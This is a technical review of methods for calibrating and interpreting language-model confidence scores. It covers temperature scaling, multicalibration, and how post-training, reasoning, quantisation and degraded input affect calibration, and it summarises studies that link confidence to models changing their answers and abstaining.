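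Another option is to predict the temperature directly. Thermometer, a method that Maohao Shen and colleagues published in 2024, trains a small extra network on several tasks to predict a suitable temperature for a new one, without needing labeled answers from the new task. This approach can also fail to transfer, because the network may not have trained on any task that resembles the new one. Testing it requires entire tasks that were left out of training.

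### Overlapping groups

A question about medical regulation belongs to both medicine and law, and separate temperatures would give it two different scores. Multicalibration avoids this by requiring one score to be calibrated within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score}=v,\ \text{group}=g) \approx v \quad \text{for every } v \text{ and } g$$

Fedorova and colleagues fit such a score in small steps:

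1. For every group and every score value, compare the score *v* with the accuracy *u* of the answers that have it.
2. Find the combination where the share of answers times (*v* − *u*)² is largest.
3. Replace the score of those answers with *u*.
4. Repeat until the remaining errors are small in every group.

In the two-domain example, every answer starts with a confidence score of 0.875. Each domain has half of the answers and an error of 0.075, so correcting one domain lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.075² = 0.0028. Correcting both changes the confidence scores to 0.80 and 0.95 and lowers the Brier score by 0.0056, from 0.1094 to 0.1038.

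Fedorova and colleagues grouped questions by topic without using subject labels. They turned each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then applied a clustering method to these lists. On MMLU, this gave 39 topics, and 38% of the questions belonged to more than one. The topics matched the official subjects quite well. For example, one contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions.

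Calibrating by topic lowered the Brier score on all four question sets, most of all on PopQA, where the score fell from 0.148 to 0.114. With a single map for all topics, the worst PopQA topic had a mean squared calibration error of 0.436, so its scores were typically off by about 66 percentage points. Calibrating by topic reduced this error to 0.090, or about 30 percentage points.

Scores that are calibrated for a topic as a whole can still be wrong for groups of answers within it. In one example, 87 answers about computer security had scores between 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.761, close to their accuracy of 74.7%. But only half of the 34 answers where the model's written reasoning had treated several options as plausible were right, compared with 91% of the other 53. Fedorova and colleagues therefore added ten groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or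 corrected an earlier step. A second language model read the reasoning and assigned the answers to these groups. On MMLU, the Brier score fell from 0.127 with topic groups alone to 0.112 with both kinds of group.

The reasoning groups also carried over better to new question sets. Adding them to the topics improved the Brier score in all twelve transfers, and using them alone improved it further in eleven. On PopQA, a correction learned on MMLU scored 0.468 with topics alone and 0.245 with reasoning groups alone, compared with 0.382 for the raw score. This makes sense because a topic found in one set may not exist in another, while an admission of doubt probably means something similar in both. In the hardest case, applying corrections learned on PopQA to MMLU, even the best correction scored 0.240, slightly worse than the raw score of 0.233.

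Neither Platt scaling nor multicalibration gives a corrected entropy. Multicalibration also needs marked answers in every group, and two more model calls per answer if it uses self-checks and reasoning groups.

### Questions with no answer key

Answers to questions such as "Is it wrong to eat meat?" or "Should voting be compulsory?" can't be marked right or wrong the way chemistry answers can. Calibration in the usual sense is therefore undefined, because there is no accuracy for the score to match. That leaves three ways to report a score.

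**Borrowing a temperature** from a domain that has an answer key puts the moral question on the same numerical scale, but no test can show whether the choice was right, and the choice can determine the result. If the model prefers one of two answers by 3 logits, the temperatures from the two-domain example give a score of either 0.80 or 0.95. Reporting the score for several plausible temperatures at least shows how much it depends on the choice. A study that finds a model "more confident" about morality than about medicine should check that the finding holds at each of these temperatures.

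**Fit to human answers.** Log loss extends easily to a target that is a distribution instead of a single correct option:

$$L = -\sum_k y_k \ln p_k$$

where $y_k$ is the share of people who chose option *k*. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* and Yan and Guo both allow targets of this kind in training, although Yan and Guo fitted their temperatures only on questions with a single correct answer. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. It doesn't fall to zero even then, because the people disagree. With a 60–40 split, the minimum is 0.673 nats.

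A temperature fitted in this way changes what the score means. If 60% of people choose the answer that the model prefers by 3 logits, the fitted temperature is 7.4 and the score is 0.60. This score predicts the share of people who agree with the answer, not the chance that the answer is right, so comparing it with a medical score of 0.60 would be misleading.

The fitted temperature also depends on the population surveyed. It would be 2.7 in a population where 75% choose the same answer, and no finite temperature would fit a population where most people choose the other answer. Anyone using this method therefore has to name the population and the date of the survey.

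One can report the raw probabilities and entropy without claiming that they are calibrated. The report would include the prompt and the list of answer options, and describe the figures only as the spread of the model's answers. Two-option questions can still be ranked by uncertainty without an answer key, because changing the temperature can't change their order. With three or more options the order can change, so only the part of the ranking that holds over a range of temperatures is worth reporting.

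## Keeping the scale valid when the model changes state

A temperature is fitted to one model in one condition. Training the model further, compressing it, switching its reasoning on or putting a long conversation before the question can make that temperature wrong, even if the subject hasn't changed.

Suppose a model answers two-option questions with a logit gap of 2 and is right 73% of the time. A temperature of 2 calibrates it, giving a score of 0.73. Further training then doubles every gap but leaves accuracy unchanged.

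| | Logit gap | T | Score | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| After training, old temperature | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| After training, refitted temperature | 4 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

With the old temperature, the model's normalised entropy-based confidence score roughly triples after training, from 0.16 to 0.47, but its answers are right no more often than before. Refitting the temperature T removes the whole increase, because the training changed only the scale of the logits. Refitting can undo any such change, since the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, divided by T.

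Real changes are rarely this simple. If accuracy rises to 85% while the gap stays at 2, the right temperature falls to 1.15. If training widens the gaps in medicine but not in law, no single temperature will calibrate both domains.

### Post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by training it on example replies and then using reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more likely. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, partly credit OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with the finding that post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, cite the same report as evidence that base models usually give calibrated probabilities for the next token. These probabilities are most useful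 for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where a single token is the whole answer. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied such questions in 2022.

For free text, Nakkiran and colleagues sample answers at a temperature of 1, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. They explain why a base model might be calibrated on this measure without being trained for it. Suppose that on many questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, and that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% and raising the other meanings in proportion would reduce the log loss by 0.023 nats per question. Base models learn by minimising log loss, so they should learn such a simple correction.

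However, the model writes one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to have that meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind are left. They rely on weaker theoretical results and on experiments to support the claim that real training reaches this point.

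Their explanation predicts calibration for base models that answer in a word or a sentence, but not after reinforcement learning, which no longer minimises log loss, or when the model reasons before answering. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, and only the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated.

Luo and colleagues measured one model after each stage of post-training, as did *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In the table, "preference training" means direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. The last stage is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check.

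| Stage | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions | The same with a temperature for each stage | ECE, OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example replies | 14.9% | 4.6% | 16.3% |
| Preference training added | 25.1% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 25.2% | 6.0% | 21.2% |

For Llama, preference training raised the ECE by 10 points, but using a separate temperature for each stage reduced that increase to 0.8 points. Most of the increase was therefore due to a change of scale. Keeping the temperature from the first stage would have made the scores badly overconfident after the second.

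*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that training on instructions generally weakened calibration, and that more training steps usually made it worse. The harm was greatest with the Alpaca dataset, whose examples resemble one another, and smaller with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. During pre-training, however, more steps improved calibration.

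### Why rewards sharpen the answers

Suppose that, given the information a model has, option A is right with probability *q* and option B otherwise. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of *q*. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy when *q* is above 0.5 is to always choose A. With *q* = 0.7, this policy earns an average reward of 0.70, while choosing A 70% of the time earns 0.58. Always choosing A has zero entropy, even though A is wrong 30% of the time.

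Developers often limit this by adding a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the base model. If the base model is calibrated, the best policy then has a logit gap of

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{2q-1}{\lambda}$$

The first term is the base model's gap, and the second comes from the reward. These are the probabilities of A for λ = 0.2:

| Chance that A is right | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning, T = 3 |
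|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.89 |

The ideal temperatures for the three rows range from 2.8 to 3.5, so this is only approximately a change of scale, but one temperature still brings every score to within about 2 points of its true value. Real training never reaches this ideal policy, but the calculation suggests why refitting a single temperature can correct so much of the error.

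*Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied the confidence that models state in words, rather than entropy. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered the average ECE from 0.337 to 0.300 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, but raised it from 0.276 to 0.380 for a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

Qwen's ECE fell after training only because its accuracy rose more than its stated confidence did. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 65.3%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus the ECE. On the three question sets, this sum rose from between 0.87 and 0.90 to between 0.95 and 0.96.

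Rewards can also be designed to improve calibration. When Yang and colleagues rewarded high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, in addition to correctness, average ECE was 0.107 for Qwen and 0.159 for Llama, with accuracy within about a point of correctness-only training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a similar reward, meant to make agreement among sampled answers a sign of correctness.

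### Reasoning on or off

Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models were no longer reliably calibrated when they reasoned step by step. Their explanation is that the model can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach, so training can't adjust that answer's probability from the start. They sampled fresh reasoning for each answer, so the near-certainty of the last token once the reasoning is complete doesn't explain the result.

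A temperature fitted without reasoning can make scores at the final answer token overconfident when the model reasons first. Suppose a model without reasoning has a logit gap of 2.6 and is right 80% of the time, which requires a temperature of 1.88. With reasoning, the gap at the final answer is 7 and the accuracy is 90%. The old temperature gives a score of 0.98, but matching the 90% accuracy requires a temperature of 3.19.

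Yang and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which slower, more reflective reasoning brought confidence closer to accuracy. They cite these studies when discussing stated confidence, so the results don't conflict with a loss of calibration in sampled answers. A model that can answer with or without reasoning needs a separate temperature for each mode, and comparisons between the modes must use the same kind of score.

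### Compression

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested this on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using the probabilities of the option letters:

| Bits per weight | Mean top probability | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.183 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.167 |
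| 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.514 |

A temperature fitted on the original model would probably still have worked down to 6 bits. At 4 bits, accuracy fell by 14 points while the mean top probability stayed the same, the reverse of the doubling example. The AUROC also fell, from 0.68 at 8 bits to 0.56 at 4 bits and 0.50 at 3 bits. Refitting the temperature could lower the confidence but couldn't restore the lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

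Much of the error at 4 bits came from the order of the options. Averaging the probabilities over four orders raised accuracy from 0.35 to 0.48, lowered mean confidence from 0.68 to 0.39, and cut the ECE to 0.087. The compressed model had often been confident in different answers when the options were reordered. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that compression can affect both how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how far a model leans towards one label, and that ECE combines the two effects in one number.

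Other results differ in size and direction. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit compression lowered the probability of the correct answer, especially where the original model was already unsure. The top probability could still stay the same if the compressed model puts more weight on wrong answers. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that most 4-bit models were only slightly less confident than the originals, though confidence dropped by 10% to 13% in a few cases.

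In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), the ECE of a biomedical model with one prompt was lower at 4 bits (0.063) than at 16 bits (0.104). The paper gives no intervals for these figures and does not treat the difference as an improvement.

A fixed discount for compressed models is therefore unlikely to work in general. For example, *BitCal-TTS* (Patarlapalli and Avvaru, 2026) multiplies its own confidence measure by a hand-set 0.85 at 4 bits. The same discount would have lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's confidence from 0.68 to 0.58, still 0.23 above its accuracy.

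Refitting at the precision in use is safer. Salem and colleagues refitted their thresholds for accepting answers at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and the error rate stayed below their 10% limit each time. Compression affected the share of questions answered more than it affected the error rate. The experiment supports refitting, but it doesn't show how a threshold set at 16 bits would have performed at 4.

Fitting a single new temperature after compression may not be enough if compression affects some knowledge domains more than others. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* notes that the earlier studies it reviews measured the overall level of confidence, not whether the ordering of domains stayed the same.

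### Degraded input

A model's weights can stay the same while its input gets worse. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two small models to identify food in photographs, with four options per question. The photographs were either clean or had one of six kinds of damage, such as blur or low light, at one of three levels of severity. This gave 18 damaged conditions and one clean one, with 100 photographs in each.

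For one of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, Ferdous fitted a temperature to the confidence it stated on separate clean photographs, then applied it everywhere:

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Strong compression | 0.95 | 0.112 | 0.028 |
| Strong blur | 0.93 | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 0.055 | 0.116 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.650 | 0.756 |

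On clean photographs, the model's confidence was about 0.90 but 99% of its answers were right, so it was underconfident. The fitted temperature of 0.50 raised its confidence. In severe low light, only 22% of its answers were right, but its confidence was still 0.87 before scaling, and the same temperature raised it to about 0.98.

Ferdous attributes the failure to the fact that scaling an almost constant signal can't add information to it. That is true, but ECE increased for a simpler reason, which is that the temperature moved the scores in the wrong direction. It raised confidence from roughly 0.89 to 0.985 in every condition, which lowers ECE only if accuracy is above about 0.94. ECE rose in 5 of the 18 damaged conditions, all with accuracy of 0.93 or lower.

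On clean photographs, the model's token probabilities detected errors much better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.49. In severe low light, however, the token probabilities fell by only 0.057 while accuracy fell by 0.77, and their AUROC was 0.62, with an interval that includes 0.5. Ferdous didn't apply a temperature to them, but it could have corrected little because accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before giving the image to the model.

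### Prompt wording and long conversations

In the experiments with option order, moving the options was enough to change a compressed model's answers, so even a small change to a prompt can matter. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* fits a separate temperature for each combination of prompt template and precision, using 200 questions to fit and 200 others to test. Fitting separate temperatures is a sensible default when the wording differs between two parts of a study.

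Long conversations can change the answers themselves. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety requests, had them debate another model for ten rounds, then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model presented information to persuade GPT-5, the figure rose to 72.7%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long political texts, and 10.8% after doing its own research on the web.

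A calibration temperature never changes which option ranks first, so it can't explain a switch from one answer to the other. But a switch can happen by chance. If a model samples one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, two samples will differ 32% of the time even if nothing has changed. Asking the question twice without the conversation gives a baseline for how often this happens.

Geng and colleagues measured changes of position but did not measure calibration, and many of their questions have no answer key. Their results show that context can affect answers a great deal, but they don't establish whether a score of 0.8 means the same at the end of a conversation as at the start.

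### Using the base model as a reference

Refitting the temperature after every change requires marked answers. Luo and colleagues avoid this by running the base and post-trained models on unmarked questions and choosing the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the base model is calibrated, the post-trained model should then be calibrated too.

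This goes wrong when the two models choose different answers, because the base model's confidence then applies to its own answer and not to the other model's. Luo and colleagues' method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), therefore uses only the questions on which the models agree.

For example, suppose every question has two options, the post-trained model always has a logit gap of 3 between them, and the base model always gives its choice a probability of 0.70. The models agree on 80% of the questions, and their shared answer is right on 80% of those. On the other 20%, the base model is right 30% of the time and the post-trained model 70%. Overall, the base model is right 70% of the time, which matches its probability of 0.70, as it should for a calibrated model. The post-trained model is right 78% of the time.

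| Questions used for the fit | T | Post-trained model's confidence | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with the base model as reference | 6.13 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Only those where the models agree (DACA) | 3.54 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| All, with marked answers | 2.37 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

DACA halves the error. When two models agree, their answer is more likely to be right than the base model's confidence suggests, so fitting on those questions can still leave the scores too low.

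Luo and colleagues also offer a proof that disagreements push the temperature up without limit. They claim that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options. This holds for two options but not always for more. For example, if the post-trained model's logits are 5, 4.9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01, the best temperature is about 1.4. Disagreements do tend to raise the temperature, though. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature for one chat model on disagreements alone, it kept climbing to very high values.

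On MMLU, they fitted a temperature for each of the 57 subjects. These are the average ECEs:

| Model | No scaling | DACA | Temperature from marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.68% | 8.60% | 9.75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.38% | 8.39% | 8.66% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 16.20% | 9.47% | 8.59% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.87% | 7.84% | 8.36% |

DACA did about as well as fitting on marked answers, but the sets of marked answers were small. Much of the remaining calibration error may be due to chance. MMLU has about 250 test questions per subject, and with ten bins, even a calibrated model would have an ECE of around 6% on a set that size. The table therefore shows that DACA removes most of the overconfidence, but is weak evidence that DACA beats fitting on marked answers.

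The reference can be a base model other than the model's own. Luo and colleagues used three small open base models to calibrate GPT-4o on medical questions, and its ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%. The best-calibrated base model gave the best result.

Tan and colleagues' method, BaseCal, also relies on the base model but fits no temperature. In its simpler version, the post-trained model writes the answer, and the confidence is the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. Both models must therefore run for every answer. The other version needs less compute. It learns a linear map from the post-trained model's last internal state to the base model's, then uses the base model's output layer to turn the result into probabilities. Learning the map requires questions but no marked answers.

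Here are the ECEs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.107 |
| BaseCal, second model | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.038 |
| BaseCal, linear map | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.034 |
| DACA | not applicable | not applicable | 0.047 |
| Temperature from marked answers | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.031 |

BaseCal nearly matched the marked answers on TriviaQA and MMLU, but on Natural Questions it left an error five times as large.

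Tan and colleagues also tested corrections learned on a different question set. Compared with learning the correction on the test domain, this left average ECE practically unchanged for the linear map (an improvement of 0.0005) but raised it by 0.0886 for an ordinary temperature. They conclude that BaseCal carries over much better, which is true in the sense that it loses less calibration.

But each figure is relative to the method's own starting point. On the four question sets in this test, the linear map had an average ECE of 0.20 in its own domain, compared with 0.06 for the temperature. Adding the loss raises the temperature's ECE to between 0.15 and 0.18, depending on how Tan and colleagues averaged, still below the linear map's 0.20. An old temperature from marked answers was less stable than BaseCal but, on average, still somewhat more accurate.

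Both methods suit post-training because the base model stays fixed while developers retrain the assistant. They would be less useful for compression if the original model were the reference. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had a mean top probability of 0.68 at both 16 and 4 bits, so matching the original's confidence would have left most of the error uncorrected.

### A test with control questions

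The most direct evidence on reusing an old correction comes from studies of damaged input. Ferdous applied a temperature fitted on clean photographs to damaged ones, and Khan and Misri applied a binned map fitted on clean text to altered text. The studies of post-training, reasoning and compression mostly measured calibration separately in each state, or refitted the correction each time, as Khan and Misri did for their 33 checkpoints. Their results show when an old temperature is likely to fail, but not how large the error would be. Geng and colleagues' results on long conversations don't address calibration.

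A study that compares two states can settle the matter for its own model with a set of control questions that have known answers:

1. Choose control questions in the same format as the study's own questions and, if possible, on the same subjects. Leave out any that the model saw in further training.
2. Ask them in both states, with the same prompt apart from the change under study, and save the raw logits.
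3. Fit a temperature in each state on half of the control questions.
4. Apply both temperatures to both states, on the other half and on the study's own questions.
5. Report all the results, with accuracy and AUROC on the control questions in each state.

Suppose the control questions behave like the opening example, with the gap growing from 2 to 4 while accuracy stays at 73%. On one of the study's own questions, the gap grows from 1 to 4.

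| Temperature | Control questions, before and after | Study question, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in both states | 0.73, 0.88 | 0.62, 0.88 |
| 4 in both states | 0.62, 0.73 | 0.56, 0.73 |
| Each state's own | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.73 |

With either shared temperature, confidence rises on the control questions even though accuracy doesn't, so that rise comes from a change of scale. Confidence on the study question rises in all three rows. In the last row, which removes the change of scale, it rises by 11 points, compared with 26 under the old temperature. If the study question's gap had grown only from 1 to 2, the last row would have shown no change.

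The report has to include accuracy because a refitted temperature depends on accuracy as well as on the scale. If the gap on the control questions doubled and accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, the new temperature would be 2.64 and the score would rise to 0.82, an increase justified by the higher accuracy.

Cox's 1958 test, which Mattei and Loureiro describe, can show whether the old temperature is still valid. One applies the old temperature to the new state's logits, then fits a further multiplier β to the result. If β is 1, the old temperature is still right. A value between 0 and 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, and a value above 1 means they don't vary enough. In the example, β is 0.5. With 200 control questions, and treating the old temperature as exact, its 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.66, well below 1. Detecting a 10% change in scale would take about 2,000 questions.

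Small differences can also come from how the model is run. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* notes that batch size, numerical precision and hardware can all alter a model's output, and that one common 8-bit method makes the output depend on batch size in a further way. Running the unchanged model twice, with different batch sizes, shows how large a difference to ignore.

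If the AUROC on the control questions falls to about 0.5 in one state, as it did at 3 bits, the scores in that state no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A new temperature can then at best make the average confidence match the average accuracy, and comparing the scores with those from the other state would be meaningless.

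## Reading the score as strength of belief

Calibration relates a score to how often a model is right, whereas belief strength is how firmly the model holds an answer. Nobody can observe belief strength directly, so the evidence has to come from behaviour. If a score measures it, a model should be more likely to keep a high-scoring answer when asked again, and less likely to abstain or to drop the answer when someone objects. The score should also predict these behaviours better than simpler explanations do, such as the difficulty of the question.

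### Keeping an answer after advice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's confidence predicts changes of mind. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, two-option questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score, which gives the same ranking as entropy when there are only two options. They fitted a temperature of 3.3 on 40,000 questions and used it in every later condition without checking that it still suited those conditions.

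The model then saw each question again, with advice presented as coming from another model. The researchers made up this adviser's answer and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out, and the researchers either showed the model its first answer or hid it. This made 36 conditions, with 2,000 questions in each.

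| Advice | Own first answer | Changed its answer | Final confidence minus ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Hidden | about 12% | 0.00 |
| Blank | Shown | 0% | +0.21 |
| Agrees | Hidden | almost 0% | +0.05 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0% | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85% | −0.30 |
| Disagrees | Shown | 39% | +0.09 |

(The 12% follows from the averages in the paper.) The "ideal" is an observer who starts from the model's calibrated confidence *c* and updates it by Bayes' rule. After disagreeing advice from an adviser with accuracy *q*, the ideal confidence in the first answer is

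$$c' = \frac{c(1-q)}{c(1-q)+(1-c)q}$$

For example, a confidence of 0.80 should fall to 0.63 when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees.

The model's initial confidence predicted which answers it would keep. When it couldn't see its first answer and the advice disagreed, it changed most answers below a certain confidence and kept most above it. That threshold was 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for 60% and 0.96 for 70%. The model therefore usually kept an answer with a score of 0.85 when the 50% adviser disagreed, but usually changed it when the 60% adviser did. An ideal observer would ignore the 50% adviser, who is only guessing, and would follow the 70% adviser only if its own confidence was below 0.70.

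Showing the model its own first answer also raised its confidence by 0.21, although this gave it no new information. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, showing it no longer made the model less likely to change its answer (33.2% changed with the answer shown, 31.3% with it hidden). Another model's answer should have had more influence than the model's own, because it is new information.

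Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model overreacts to disagreement. When the model couldn't see its first answer, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal change after disagreeing advice, but only 1.10 times as far after agreeing advice. The size of this overreaction depends on the temperature, T. In log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the ideal change depends only on the adviser's accuracy and is 0.85 for an adviser who is right 70% of the time. The observed change is the change in the logit gap divided by T, so it would be 3.3 times as large with raw probabilities. The comparison between disagreement and agreement is more reliable, because T divides both changes by the same number.

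Two other things make the comparison with the ideal approximate. The ECE was 0.09 after the fit, far more than chance would produce with 40,000 answers, so the starting confidences were still somewhat wrong. The formula also treats the adviser's errors as independent of the model's, although according to the prompt, both had trained on the same data.

GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model showed the same two biases. A regression fitted to Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on four-choice trivia also predicted its confidence and changes of answer on school mathematics, so the link between score and behaviour held in both subjects.

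### Declining to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied abstention. They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, into four-choice questions. They used 1,000 of these to fit a temperature for each model and another 1,000 for the experiments. The models first had to choose one of the four answers, which gave a confidence score. The researchers then gave them the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

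| Model | Fitted T | Accuracy when forced to answer | Abstained when allowed | Confidence at which it abstained half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 63.7% | 56.6% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.1 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 29.3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 80B | 4.9 | 65.8% | 43.8% | 0.68 |

DeepSeek's temperature is probably so high because the model wrote at length before answering, despite the instruction to reply with a single number, which left little uncertainty in the answer itself. GPT-4o's value of 0.77 is uncertain because the paper's regression on confidence alone implies 0.56.

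For GPT-4o, a rise of 0.1 in calibrated confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The paper measures how well each factor predicts abstention with a pseudo-R², the proportion by which the factor reduces log loss compared with predicting the average abstention rate for every question. Confidence was the best predictor, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, compared with 0.019 for question difficulty, 0.017 for the topic and wording of the question, and 0.005 for the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. However, confidence still left most of the variation unexplained.

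Models with the same calibrated score abstained at different rates. On a question of average difficulty with a score of 0.7, the fitted curves give a 15% chance of abstaining for Gemma, 47% for Qwen and 56% for DeepSeek. Abstention reflects caution as well as confidence, so a cautious model and an unsure one can abstain equally often.

Kumaran and colleagues tried to control how cautious the models were by telling them to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. A model that followed this rule using its calibrated confidence would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80% when its confidence was 80%. DeepSeek came close, with even odds of answering or abstaining at 76%. Qwen reached even odds at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it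 abstain most at a threshold of 100%.

The main evidence for the causal claim in the paper's title is an experiment that changed Gemma's internal activations. The researchers took 25 questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining and 25 where the margin was small, and computed the average difference in activations between the two groups. Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28% of new questions. Adding the difference while it processed them lowered abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. The paper attributes two thirds of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers.

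This evidence is weaker than it seems. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The researchers built the intervention from the margin between abstaining and the most probable answer, then used changes in that same margin to explain the result. The experiment shows that they found a direction that controls the decision, but not that the decision was caused by the confidence measured beforehand, when abstaining wasn't possible.

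Gemma's activations also contained information about abstention that the score did not capture. After the researchers controlled for the probabilities of all four options and their entropy, a predictor trained on the activations just before the forced answer still predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.75. Even a perfect measurement of entropy would therefore have left out part of what determined whether the model answered.

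### Confidence stated in words

In the same study, each model saw its forced answer again and rated it on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Their ECE ranged from 0.16 to 0.27 across the four models, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for the calibrated probabilities, and their AUROC from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75. (The paper also gives AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.90 from the fitting stage. One fitted number can't explain so large a drop, so those figures probably measure something else.)

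The ratings did much better at predicting abstention. These are pseudo-R² values, where the controls are question difficulty, topic and wording, and the availability of relevant text:

| Model | Controls only | With raw probability | With calibrated probability | With stated confidence | With calibrated and stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
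| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted abstention about as well as the calibrated probability did, and the two together predicted it better than either alone. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state. Low ratings and abstention may also both come from a trained habit of caution that the answer probabilities don't fully reflect.

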